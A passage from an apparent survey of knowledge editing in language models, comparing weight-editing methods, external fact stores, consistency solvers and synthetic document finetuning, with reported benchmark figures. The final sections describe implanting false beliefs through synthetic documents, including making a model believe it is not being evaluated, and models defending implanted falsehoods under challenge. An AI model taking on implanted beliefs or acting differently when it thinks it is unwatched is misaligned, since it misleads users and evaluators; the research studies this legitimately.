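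On GPT-2 XL, nearly every ROME edit succeeded, and the edits held for 96.4 percent of paraphrases. The model preferred the right answer on 75.4 percent of neighbourhood prompts, down from 78.1 percent before editing. Finetuning one layer installed every fact but reduced the score on neighbourhood prompts to 40.4 percent. This contrast is the best evidence for the precision of the approach. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine but still gave the same field as before for Robert Millikan, another physicist.

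However, an edit counts as successful if the new answer is merely more probable than the original, even at 3 percent to 2 percent, so the original answer can persist despite a high score.

### Many edits at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, writes thousands together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, to preserve old associations and memorise new ones. ROME requires the new value exactly, and MEMIT only minimises the error. With the new keys as the columns of *K*₁ and the gaps between their desired and current values as the columns of *R*, MEMIT's change to one layer is

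Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where *C*₀ is a version of *C* scaled by a factor that determines how much weight the old associations get. In the two-dimensional example, with *C*₀ as the identity, a single MEMIT edit would move the value for *k*∗ only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), which supports both universities equally.

MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first searches for the vector that the stream should contain after layer 8. It then updates the layers in order, trying to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target at layer 3, a fifth of the remaining gap at layer 4, and so on until layer 8, where it tries to close all that remains. It recomputes the activations after each update, so later layers can make up for what earlier ones missed.

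MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J in 7.4 hours, or less than three seconds per fact. It succeeded on 98.9 percent of the edits and 88.6 percent of paraphrases, but neighbourhood accuracy fell from 83.5 to 73.7 percent. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 percent on all three measures.

Meng and colleagues define a valid batch of edits as one that never gives two objects for the same subject and relation, and they removed such conflicts from CounterFact before testing. If an editor put both of Cavalli's universities into one batch, the least-squares objective would pull the result toward the average of the two values. That average might make both names more likely or neither, and it would not mark them as alternatives.

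### Protecting old associations

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced MEMIT's compromise between old and new with a constraint. They take 100,000 random facts from Wikipedia, compute their keys *K*₀, and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component, known as the null space. A projection matrix *P* then removes every other part of the update, so that

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

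The edit therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged for every protected key. In practice this holds only approximately, because real keys have some component in nearly every direction and the method treats small components as zero.

*P* does not depend on the new fact, so an editor can compute it once and reuse it, which Fang and colleagues count as an advantage. This independence is a drawback for contradictions, because the protected facts may include some that the new fact makes false. If the Wikipedia sample listed Cavalli among Ukopnwm's graduates, the constraint would protect that association as firmly as an unrelated fact such as the capital of Poland. In the constructed example, suppose the paraphrase's key (0.8, 0.6) is protected. An update within the null space can still install Ohfgrgr at (1, 0), but the paraphrase keeps its old value of (1.4, 0), which supports only Ukopnwm.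 If Cavalli's own key lay entirely within the protected directions, no permitted update could change his university.

AlphaEdit therefore has no equivalent of AGM's contraction step, and is closer to adding a sentence to a belief base without checking for contradictions.

AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the outputs for keys from earlier edits, which makes those edits harder to correct. If a later edit uses the same key as an earlier one, the objective gives equal weight to moving the output to the new value and to leaving it unchanged. The resulting update moves the output less than halfway to the new value in any one layer, although updates in further layers can move it closer.

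Fang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model preferred the desired answer.

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Finetuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| MEND | 63.2 | 61.2 | 45.4 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
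| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit clearly does best here, but its neighbourhood score is still more than 20 points below the unedited model's, so protecting the sampled keys does not protect everything.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, success on edited prompts fell to 48 or 49 percent in all four models they tested, about what choosing randomly between the two answers would give. At 10,000 edits it was back to 98 percent in GPT-J and 69 percent in Llama 3 8B, while the other two models did not recover. A real limit on the number of edits would probably not disappear when more are added, so the drop at 5,000 may partly be an artefact. The method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently, but worked well on Qwen 2.5.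 Edited models often wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

### Learned editors

MEND, which appears in the table above, instead trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to do the editing. The hypernetwork takes the gradient that ordinary finetuning would use for the new fact and transforms it into a weight update. It learns to do this from many practice edits, so researchers don't have to work out where facts are stored or derive a formula. Once trained, it is very fast. In the MEMIT paper's tests, MEND processed 10,000 edits in 98 seconds, but its performance was already declining at six edits, and at 10,000 it had almost no effect on the model. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, it was effective 99.1 percent of the time but scored only 65.4 percent on paraphrases and 37.9 percent on neighbourhood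 prompts.

### What an update can express

A ROME edit consists of two vectors. One determines which keys the edit affects, and the other determines what the layer adds for those keys. The search for *v*∗ only raises the probability of the new object and penalizes changes to the subject's general description. Neither vector records the fact's date, its source or whether it is disputed, so the update, like the triple it comes from, does not distinguish a correction from a change in the world.

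Only the residual *v*∗ − *Wk*∗ compares the old value with the new one in the calculation. It would also be large for a person the model had learned nothing about, so a large residual doesn't show that the new fact contradicts a stored one. The editing software computes the residual once, and the model never receives it as an input.

An editor can work around these limits by installing a different fact. The editor could change the model's answers about "the second biography of Niels Cavalli", which corresponds to storing reports in AGM, or make "disputed" the new object for Cavalli's university. But "disputed" would be one more answer competing with Ukopnwm, with no link to the two names in dispute, and the editor would have to know about the conflict beforehand.

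Edits leave traces that an outsider can find by examining the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how the rank-one form of ROME's update can help identify the edited layer. A model answering a question about Cavalli cannot examine its own weights in this way.

### The dispute over localisation

Locate-and-edit methods are based on the assumption that locating a fact in a model's weights helps to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at various layers, and checked whether edits worked best at the layers that tracing had identified. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Layer choice alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation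 in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as layers 16 to 20.

The result partly reflects how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and other methods, such as finetuning. In these experiments, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variation.

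Defenders of locate-and-edit methods can reply that ROME never depended on finding a separate layer for each fact. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. In their layer-by-layer tests, edits generalised best on average at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where the average tracing effects were also strongest. Hase and colleagues agree that tracing helped reveal that token's importance. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

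This reply defends the technique convincingly, but accepting it means abandoning the comparison with a spreadsheet cell. The reply also fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have more than one possible path through the layers. If an edit at layer 6 works on a fact that tracing finds at layer 18, the weights at layer 18 are unchanged and may still support the original answer, in which case the new answer outweighs the original without replacing it.

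### Methods of 2025 and 2026

AlphaEdit is still a standard baseline for editing single facts. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than those in the original experiments, using realistic updates such as a company's new chief executive. They required the model to produce the new answer, which is a stricter test than comparing two probabilities.

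| Method | Original question | Rephrased question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3% | 37.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 61.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 63.2% |

All three methods scored below 5 percent on the standard questions that use the new fact as one step towards another answer. If rewording shifts the key, as in the constructed example, we would expect the gap between original and rephrased questions, but Gao and colleagues did not measure the keys.

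Much of the recent work on locate-and-edit methods concerns longer texts. UnKE and AnyEdit, both from 2025, can install a whole paragraph as the answer to a question. *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a model edited this way may recite the paragraph almost perfectly and still fail when asked about a detail in it. On ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, UnKE scored 93 out of 100 for whole texts in Llama 3 8B but 27 for questions about details. The paper's method, also called FABLE, first generates questions and answers about the individual facts in a text and adjusts layers 4 to 6 to fit them. It then adjusts layer 7 to produce the full text, with a penalty for disturbing the individual facts. This raised the score for whole texts to 98 and the score for questions about details to 54.

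Editing with whole texts removes one of the limits described above, because a paragraph can include dates and sources or state that two biographies disagree. A model edited with such a paragraph could in principle answer that Cavalli's university is disputed and name both universities. It would be repeating a conflict that whoever wrote the paragraph had noticed. FABLE's low score on details also suggests that the model might often leave out one of the names.

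FABLE is also closer to finetuning than to overwriting a single stored entry, since it optimises the weights of several layers on generated examples. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on whether changing the weights is worthwhile at all. It reports that such edits consistently damage a model's core abilities and that a simple retrieval system outperformed every weight-editing method tested.

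## The view that new facts belong in a separate store

A model's operators can keep new facts in a database or a file of notes and supply them when they are relevant to a question, instead of changing the model's weights. To correct Cavalli's university, they would change one entry. In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) argued that factual corrections belong in such a store, and that direct editing is the wrong remedy however well any single method performs.

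### The case against using weights as a database

Pinter and Elhadad argue that because a model learns to continue text plausibly, it should repeat any mistake that most writers make. If most people wrote that Los Angeles was the capital of California, a model that completed the sentence that way would have learned its task well. They also cite experiments in which models gave inconsistent answers to related questions. Models have become much more accurate since 2023, but they still learn most of their facts by predicting text.

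There are also too many facts for editors to keep up to date. Wikidata, a public database, had about 107 million notable items in October 2023, and events change some of them every day. Editors would have to choose which facts to update, and their choices would introduce bias. Edits could also change obscure facts by accident, and nobody would notice, because tests for side effects rarely cover them. A new answer would not help when a question has a false premise. If someone asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should challenge the question.

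Pinter and Elhadad add that one new fact can require changes to many others, and that finding them all is computationally hard even in a truth maintenance system. This difficulty also arises in a database, where someone who corrects Cavalli's entry must still find the list of Ukopnwm's graduates and correct that too.

An external store makes answers easier to trace. The system can cite the document behind an answer and let the user judge how far to trust it, whereas an edited weight matrix has no place for a citation. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) adds an argument about reversibility. Suppose an assistant has recorded a client's budget as $30,000, reads that it has risen to $50,000, and learns a week later that the increase was a mistake. To undo the change, it needs the old figure and a record of which figure replaced it. Operators can also reverse a weight edit, but only if they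 saved the update or a copy of the original weights.

### How a stored fact reaches the answer

The simplest method is retrieval. Software converts the question and the stored texts into vectors, finds the texts whose vectors are closest to the question's, and pastes them into the prompt. The model gives the new answer, that Cavalli studied at Ohfgrgr, if the software finds the right text and the model follows it over the fact in its weights. Removing the text from the prompt restores the original answer.

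In-context editing adds examples of how to use the new fact. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) describes it as a training-free method that places demonstrations in the prompt. In IKE, which Ce Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, some demonstrations state a new fact and repeat it as the answer, others give the new answer to a reworded question, and a third group keeps the original answer to an unrelated question. The demonstrations are meant to teach the model when to apply an edit and when not to. Whether the model gives the new answer still depends on how it processes the prompt, and the original answer returns when the prompt changes.

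*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced SERAC, which stores edits as text. Before the original model runs, a scope classifier estimates whether the question falls under one of the edits. If it does, a second, smaller model answers using the question and the edit. Otherwise the original model answers as usual. Deleting an edit restores the original behaviour. The two added parts are trained separately. The classifier learns from pairs of edits and questions, labelled 1 if the edit should affect the answer and 0 if not, and the second model learns to produce the right answer when given a relevant edit. Because the original model never receives the new fact, its old answer can't override an edit that the classifier has matched to the question. But if the classifier misses the match, for example by failing to connect "alma mater" with the edit about Cavalli's university, the original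 model gives its old answer.

GRACE, which Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced in 2023, attaches a codebook to one layer of the network without changing the network's weights. Each entry contains a key (the activation that an edited prompt produced at that layer), a value (a learned output vector), and a radius. When a new prompt's activation falls within the radius of the nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's output. The model gives its original answer when the activation falls outside that radius or after someone deletes the entry.

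GRACE compares answers when it adds an edit. If a nearby entry has a different answer, GRACE shrinks that entry's radius to half the distance between the two keys and gives the new entry the same radius. This works when the two prompts are different questions. If an editor supplies both of Cavalli's universities for exactly the same prompt, the distance is zero, so both radii become zero and neither entry applies to any other prompt.

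WISE (Peng Wang and colleagues, 2024) copies the second matrix of one MLP layer and edits only the copy, which it calls a side memory. A router computes the length of the vector (*W*′ − *W*)*k*, where *W* is the original matrix, *W*′ is the copy and *k* is the current key. The layer uses the copy if this length exceeds a threshold and the original otherwise. Training makes the length large for edited questions and small for unrelated ones. The original matrix remains intact, so disabling the side memory recovers the original answer.

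WISE computes the router's number every time the model answers, whereas ROME computes its residual only once. But both values would also be large for an edit about someone absent from the model's training data, so the router's number indicates relevance rather than contradiction.

### The comparison at ICML 2026

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, which Wanying Ren, Xin Song and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a theory of why local edits do wide damage, together with a large comparison of methods. The theory concerns how a layer's activations vary across *n* different inputs. One can describe this variation by a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σₖ that measures how much the activations vary along it. Their typical size along direction *k* is σₖ/√*n*. If an edit shifts the activations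 by *c*ₖ in that direction, the shift relative to the typical size is

*R*ₖ = √*n* |*c*ₖ| / σₖ

Suppose activations typically have size 5 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and an edit shifts both by 0.01. The shift is 0.2 percent of the typical size in the first direction and ten times the typical size in the second. Real layers have such extremes. For example, the largest singular value in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B is about four million times the smallest. If successive edits shift activations in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits and can affect unrelated answers through later layers.

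The algebra is right, but as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the model uses the weak directions for anything. They found that ROME and MEMIT became less reliable as the distortion grew, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96. But reliability and distortion both change as edits accumulate, so they could correlate without one causing the other. For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Single edits by ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit also appear to shift Llama 3.1 8B's activations by the same average amount, to two decimal places, at each reported layer from 10 to 30. The methods make different updates, so part of the measured shift probably has another source.

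The comparison itself is more persuasive. It covers six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tests both single edits and long sequences. The models had to write their answers unaided, whereas many earlier tests supplied the correct answer's preceding tokens when scoring each token. A larger model then judged whether each answer matched the target, and its judgements agreed with human ones in 96 percent of a sample of 250.

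The retrieval baseline was Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), from *Knowledge Updating?* (2025). SCR first checks whether an external collection of facts covers the question. If it does, SCR adds the relevant text to the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers directly. The table gives scores in percent for Llama 3.1 8B after each method applied, one after another, all the edits in ZsRE, a question-answering dataset.

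| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Implications and aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

The scores for unrelated questions evidently measure agreement with a reference answer, since even the unedited model gets only 14 percent. GRACE works when a prompt repeats the edited wording but almost never when the wording changes, presumably because paraphrases fall outside the radius. WISE and GRACE both avoid overwriting the original weights, so their results also show that a separate store is not enough by itself, because the system has to recognise when to use it.

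Retrieval beat every weight-editing method on the average of the measures, both on single facts and on a dataset of longer events, but it did not lead on every measure. After single edits to Qwen3-14B, ROME gave the new answer 68 percent of the time and the retrieval method SCR 49 percent. The claim that weight edits consistently damage core abilities also needs qualification. On five mathematics benchmarks, a reasoning model averaged 53.5 percent before editing, 53.1 percent after 100 AlphaEdit edits, and zero after 100 ROME edits.

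SCR also has an easier task than its competitors, because the new answer is in its prompt. Comparing them is fair for someone choosing a system to deploy, but it does not measure how well a model can learn a new fact. SCR also takes extra time on each answer, because it has to search the store and read a longer prompt. Editing weights takes longer than adding a fact to the store, but it does not slow later answers.

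### Solvers that check a model's answers

None of these editing methods checks whether the stored facts are consistent with each other. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) adds this check, also outside the model. The system queries a model with true-or-false questions, stores each answer with the model's confidence, and applies rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Each answer and rule has a weight, which is the penalty for overriding it. A solver then looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty, a problem known as weighted MaxSAT.

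In one of their examples, the model answers that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that its confidence is 0.6 for "plant", 0.9 for "tree" and 0.8 for "vertebrate". One rule, with weight 0.8, requires every tree to be a plant. Another, with weight 1.0, forbids anything from being both a plant and a vertebrate.

| Change | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|
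| Keep all three | Plant-vertebrate rule, 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drop "plant" | Answer, 0.6; tree rule, 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Drop "plant" and "tree" | Answers, 0.6 and 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Drop "vertebrate" | Answer, 0.8 | 0.8 |

The model was less confident about "plant" than about "vertebrate", but the solver drops "vertebrate" because dropping "plant" would cause a further clash with "tree". If the rule against being both a plant and a vertebrate had a weight of only 0.7, the solver would keep all three answers and break the rule, since that would carry the smallest penalty. BeliefBank could then hold a contradiction that anyone could find by listing the broken rules, but the system does nothing further with it.

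In a test on 85 animals and plants, the solver raised consistency from 72.5 to 96.0 percent. Accuracy, measured by a score that penalizes both false positives and missed truths, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. Kassner and colleagues also fed stored answers back to the model as context for later questions, which raised accuracy further, to 86.6. For instance, the model stopped answering that swallows have gills when the context included the fact that they are not fish.

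These gains partly reflect how the system was tested. The raw model said yes far too often, even to "a poodle is a bathroom", and rules about mutually exclusive categories are well suited to correcting that. The researchers also used the same rules to work out many of the reference answers from a smaller hand-labelled set. The solver also introduced errors, such as changing "a rat is not a cat" to "a rat is a cat" because several weak rules, about things like having a tail and catching mice, together outweighed a strong one.

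Later systems need fewer handwritten rules. ConCoRD, from Eric Mitchell and colleagues in 2022, generates several candidate answers to each question. A separate model, trained to recognise entailment and contradiction between sentences, estimates which candidates are compatible, and a MaxSAT solver picks the best combination. REFLEX, which Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2023, prompts the language model for statements that would support or undermine each possible answer. It builds a graph from these statements and the model's confidence in them, and a solver revises the graph to reduce conflicts. Both systems get their rules, as well as their beliefs, from models that can make mistakes.

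All three systems aim to remove contradictions. If a model gave Ukopnwm a confidence of 0.55 and Ohfgrgr 0.45, and a strong rule allowed only one university, the solver would label Ohfgrgr false. The model's weights would not change, so it could still produce either name. The revised label, however, would not show that the evidence had been nearly even.

### Memories that keep versions

Mem0, which keeps notes for AI agents, adds, updates and deletes them as new information arrives. *ChronoMem* (2026) points out that once such a system overwrites a note, the earlier state is often no longer accessible, so errors can accumulate and planted falsehoods can spread. ChronoMem adds version control and rollback. Zep instead keeps a graph that records when each fact held and when the system received it, and *TOKI* (2026) uses the same two kinds of date to resolve contradictions. *PACMI* (2026) applies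 truth maintenance to notes in ordinary language, so a language model has to infer how new evidence bears on old notes.

Keeping old versions is compatible with never recording a conflict. If a system treats the latest value as current, it applies a rule of precedence, and the second Cavalli biography wins merely because it arrived second. The memory that Qin and Lu built, P-Mem, can do more. A language model compares each new observation with the current value and picks an operation:

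- Accept makes the new value current and marks the old one as superseded. This suits Spain's victory in the World Cup final.
- Reject makes the new value current and marks the old one as wrong, which suits a correction.
- Contest keeps the old value provisionally, flags it as disputed and stores the new one as an alternative. This suits the two biographies.
- Resolve settles a dispute in favour of one alternative, for example after somebody consults the university's register.
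- Revoke withdraws the current value and restores the one it replaced.

A further operation records additional support for the current value. P-Mem deletes nothing, and each value keeps its source and date.

Qin and Lu tested this with 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object and nothing indicated which was newer or more reliable. Eight irrelevant reports followed, then a check that established where the object was. A separate test introduced a mistaken update and later withdrew it without restating the old value.

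| Memory | Conflict kept open | Right answer once settled | Old value recovered after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed notes | 96.4% | 57.1% | 92.0–97.9% |
| Graphiti, the graph behind Zep | 10.7% | 39.3% | 0% |
| P-Mem | 100% | 97.9% | 100% |

A store that kept only the latest value did not record the conflict, and one that deleted replaced values could not restore them after the mistaken update. Graphiti kept the old value in that test but had no operation for making it current again.

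P-Mem's perfect scores come from tests designed to exercise its own operations. Every system tested used a model with only four billion parameters, and a stronger model might do much better with unprocessed notes. Ordinary conversations were much harder for P-Mem because people refer to the same thing in different ways. Even with a larger model extracting the facts from chat histories, the system filed 20,141 facts under 18,050 headings, so most headings had only one value. If P-Mem files one biography under "Cavalli's university" and the other under "where Cavalli read finance", it will not find the conflict.

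Giving later facts precedence may be enough when they should override earlier ones. On a benchmark with that rule, a model using a plain list of facts with order numbers answered 94 percent of direct questions correctly at the shortest length, compared with 95 percent using P-Mem. When questions required combining several facts, accuracy was 14 percent with the list and 41 percent with P-Mem, probably because the model using the list had to work out again at every step which version of each fact was current.

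A contested entry in P-Mem meets the definition of an unresolved conflict because it keeps both values and marks that they clash. However, the mark is a label in a database, and adding it does not change the language model's weights. The model helps create the label and can read it when the software puts it in a prompt.

### When the model ignores the store

The main objection to external stores is that the original answer remains in the weights and the model may give it anyway. Pinter and Elhadad concede this, citing tests on time-sensitive questions in which GPT-3 often used retrieved information correctly but also often gave outdated answers. Facts that appeared frequently in training may be especially hard to override. When an answer draws on both the store and the weights, a user may also be unable to tell which part came from which, and this weakens the claim that a store makes answers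 traceable.

Defenders of a separate store can cite Jeripity Venkata's finding that newer models almost always follow a document when the prompt tells them to rely on it alone. SERAC avoids the problem by sending questions about edited facts to another model, although its scope classifier can send a question to the wrong model. Weight editing doesn't reliably suppress the original knowledge either. Ren and colleagues edited a reasoning model to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth. The model began with "Dagobert" but then switched to Clovis I, apparently because it connected Dagobert with the Frankish kings. SCR scored 84 percent on questions about edited facts, against 69 percent for AlphaEdit, which suggests that retrieval has the smaller problem. However, SCR's score doesn't separate failed searches from cases in which the model ignored the retrieved text.

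The reply is weaker for models that must work without the store. Anyone who downloads an open model without its store will get the original answer about Cavalli. *K-Edit* (2025) points out that an edited model can replace the original in any existing system, while retrieval requires a database and changes how the system calls the model. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) agrees with much of the criticism of current methods but argues that models in use should be able to learn new facts and that developers should be able to control a model's individual beliefs.

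## The view that a model must be trained until it treats the new fact as known

A model that learned in training that cakes bake at 350°F can use that fact to complete a sentence about oven temperatures, write a recipe, program an oven, or correct someone who gives a different figure. Some researchers argue that editing should teach a model a new fact much as training taught it the old one, through many different texts, until the model uses the fact unprompted and defends it when challenged.

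Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is the main method of this kind. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described it in April 2025, and *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) refined it and compared it with prompting and AlphaEdit. Much of the interest comes from AI safety research. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives the example of convincing a model that it is not being evaluated, so that researchers can see how it behaves when it believes this. Another use is to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Neither use would work if the model only pretended to believe the claim.

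### From one claim to 40,000 documents

SDF starts from a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. One claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The universe context for this claim names an invented discoverer, Dr Elena Marconi, and describes a study of 14 million trades, an explanation based on brain scans, and a hedge fund that improved its predictions by using the effect.

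These details settle questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, a year on Earth might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. AGM leaves such choices to the reasoner, whereas in SDF the writer of the universe context makes them. For Cavalli, the writer could say that he studied at Ohfgrgr and that the first biographer had confused him with a cousin.

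The remaining steps are largely automatic:

1. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It then proposes specific documents of each type and writes them.
2. A model criticises each document and revises it.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and leave the tag out of the training loss, so the model learns to predict what follows the tag but not to produce the tag itself.
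4. They add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They finetune a chat model on the mixture with LoRA, using next-token prediction.

The main experiments used rank-64 adapters, with 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each claim. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens and cost around $80 per claim to generate. The method had changed little by November 2026, when *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied it to Qwen3.5-27B, with 75 document types for each of 11 key facts and 40 ideas for each type.

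Most claims began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. To test whether variety also mattered, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate the documents. At the low end, the documents were only paraphrases of the universe context. Variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at using the claim in other tasks. This is probably the best evidence for the general view, because it suggests that a model can learn to state a fact through repetition but needs broader training to apply it.

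Revising the documents helped most when it made them agree more closely with the universe context and state it more directly. Realism mattered much less. It made no clear difference whether the documents credited the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none, and even an explicit warning that a document was false weakened only the least plausible claims. A human reader would weigh all of these things, but the source of a claim seems to have had little effect on the training.

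### How to test for more than repetition

Wang and colleagues measured belief with four kinds of question about the implanted claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* objects that a model can do well on these questions just by having the false statement in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Such a model does not believe the statement in any interesting sense, the paper argues, so the questions measure the wrong thing.

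Slocum and colleagues responded with a broader measure, belief depth. An implanted claim is deep to the extent that the model uses it in related contexts (generality), holds to it despite scrutiny and challenge (robustness), and represents it internally as it represents genuine knowledge. They tested 24 claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and implanted one claim at a time.

| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
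|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| After cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Assad failed in December 2024 | None |

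The cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. An after-cutoff claim has no original answer to displace, so implanting it is closer to AGM's expansion than to revision. At least one claim in this class, about attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, is true as worded in the published list. In the other classes, a new answer competes with a stored one, and the strength of the stored answer affected SDF's success. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer explained about 60 percent of the variation in that success on most measures.

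For the prompting baseline, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective. For AlphaEdit, they broke the universe context into single-sentence claims and rewrote each as a subject with an old and a new object. The claims fit this format poorly. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment. Adding that context lengthens the sentence, and the key that AlphaEdit takes from the end of the subject then mixes the subject with everything before it. Using more rewrites of each claim did not consistently improve the results. AlphaEdit's poor results are good evidence that it is unsuited to narratives, but weaker evidence about how well it edits the single facts it was designed for.

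Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response agreed with the implanted claim or with the original fact, and the researchers discarded responses it judged ambiguous. Under its instructions for open-ended questions, a response was ambiguous if it had substantial elements of both versions. The researchers would therefore probably have discarded a response saying that sources disagree about the temperature for cakes. The belief rates compare the two answers fairly, but they don't reliably show how often a model mentions both.

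The researchers tested generality without asking about the claim itself. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets, which depend on how fast ovens wear out. Prompting and SDF both led models to use the implanted claims widely, although less often when the claims were egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed. When a user asked whether finance students should take neuroscience courses, the prompted and SDF models recommended it and cited Dr Marconi, while the AlphaEdit model gave ordinary advice without mentioning her. SDF also worked when the researchers asked about the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

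Some of this is recall. In its answer about finance courses, the SDF model repeated the 14 million trades and the hedge fund's gains from the universe context. Applying memorised details to a new question is useful, but it is easier than working out a consequence that no document mentioned.

### Challenges, arguments and evidence

Prompting did about as well as SDF until the researchers challenged the implanted claims. In one test, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when they had rejected it. The SDF model still gave the false result, including the invented margin of 52 to 48 percent, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the true one. Over the full set of claims, the instruction lowered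 the SDF model's belief rate only slightly but lowered the prompted model's a great deal.

In the adversarial debate, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and argued against the model's claims over four turns. SDF models mostly kept their claims, and some argued that Claude was wrong. The Kansas model, when asked how such a narrow vote could have changed the law immediately, replied that high rural turnout had offset the suburbs and that legal challenges were continuing. A prompted model in the same debate ended by apologising for a "problematic" story but never gave the real result.

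However, the published Kansas debate was not a very hard test. Claude attacked the story's plausibility but never told the SDF model that voters had rejected the amendment, and Claude's last message assumed that it had passed. A model can get through that kind of debate by being good at elaborating.

The researchers also showed models outside facts that contradicted the implanted claims. SDF models usually kept the claim and reconciled it with the fact, often by vaguely saying that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding". They treated the two statements as compatible, which is nearly the opposite of marking a contradiction.

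Evidence was more effective than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed, true account, SDF models stopped asserting many of their implanted claims. But a search that returned the false account had a comparable effect on the unedited model, which had never been trained on it. The SDF models therefore reversed mainly because they followed the context, and the result does not show that the original answer had persisted in the weights and resurfaced.

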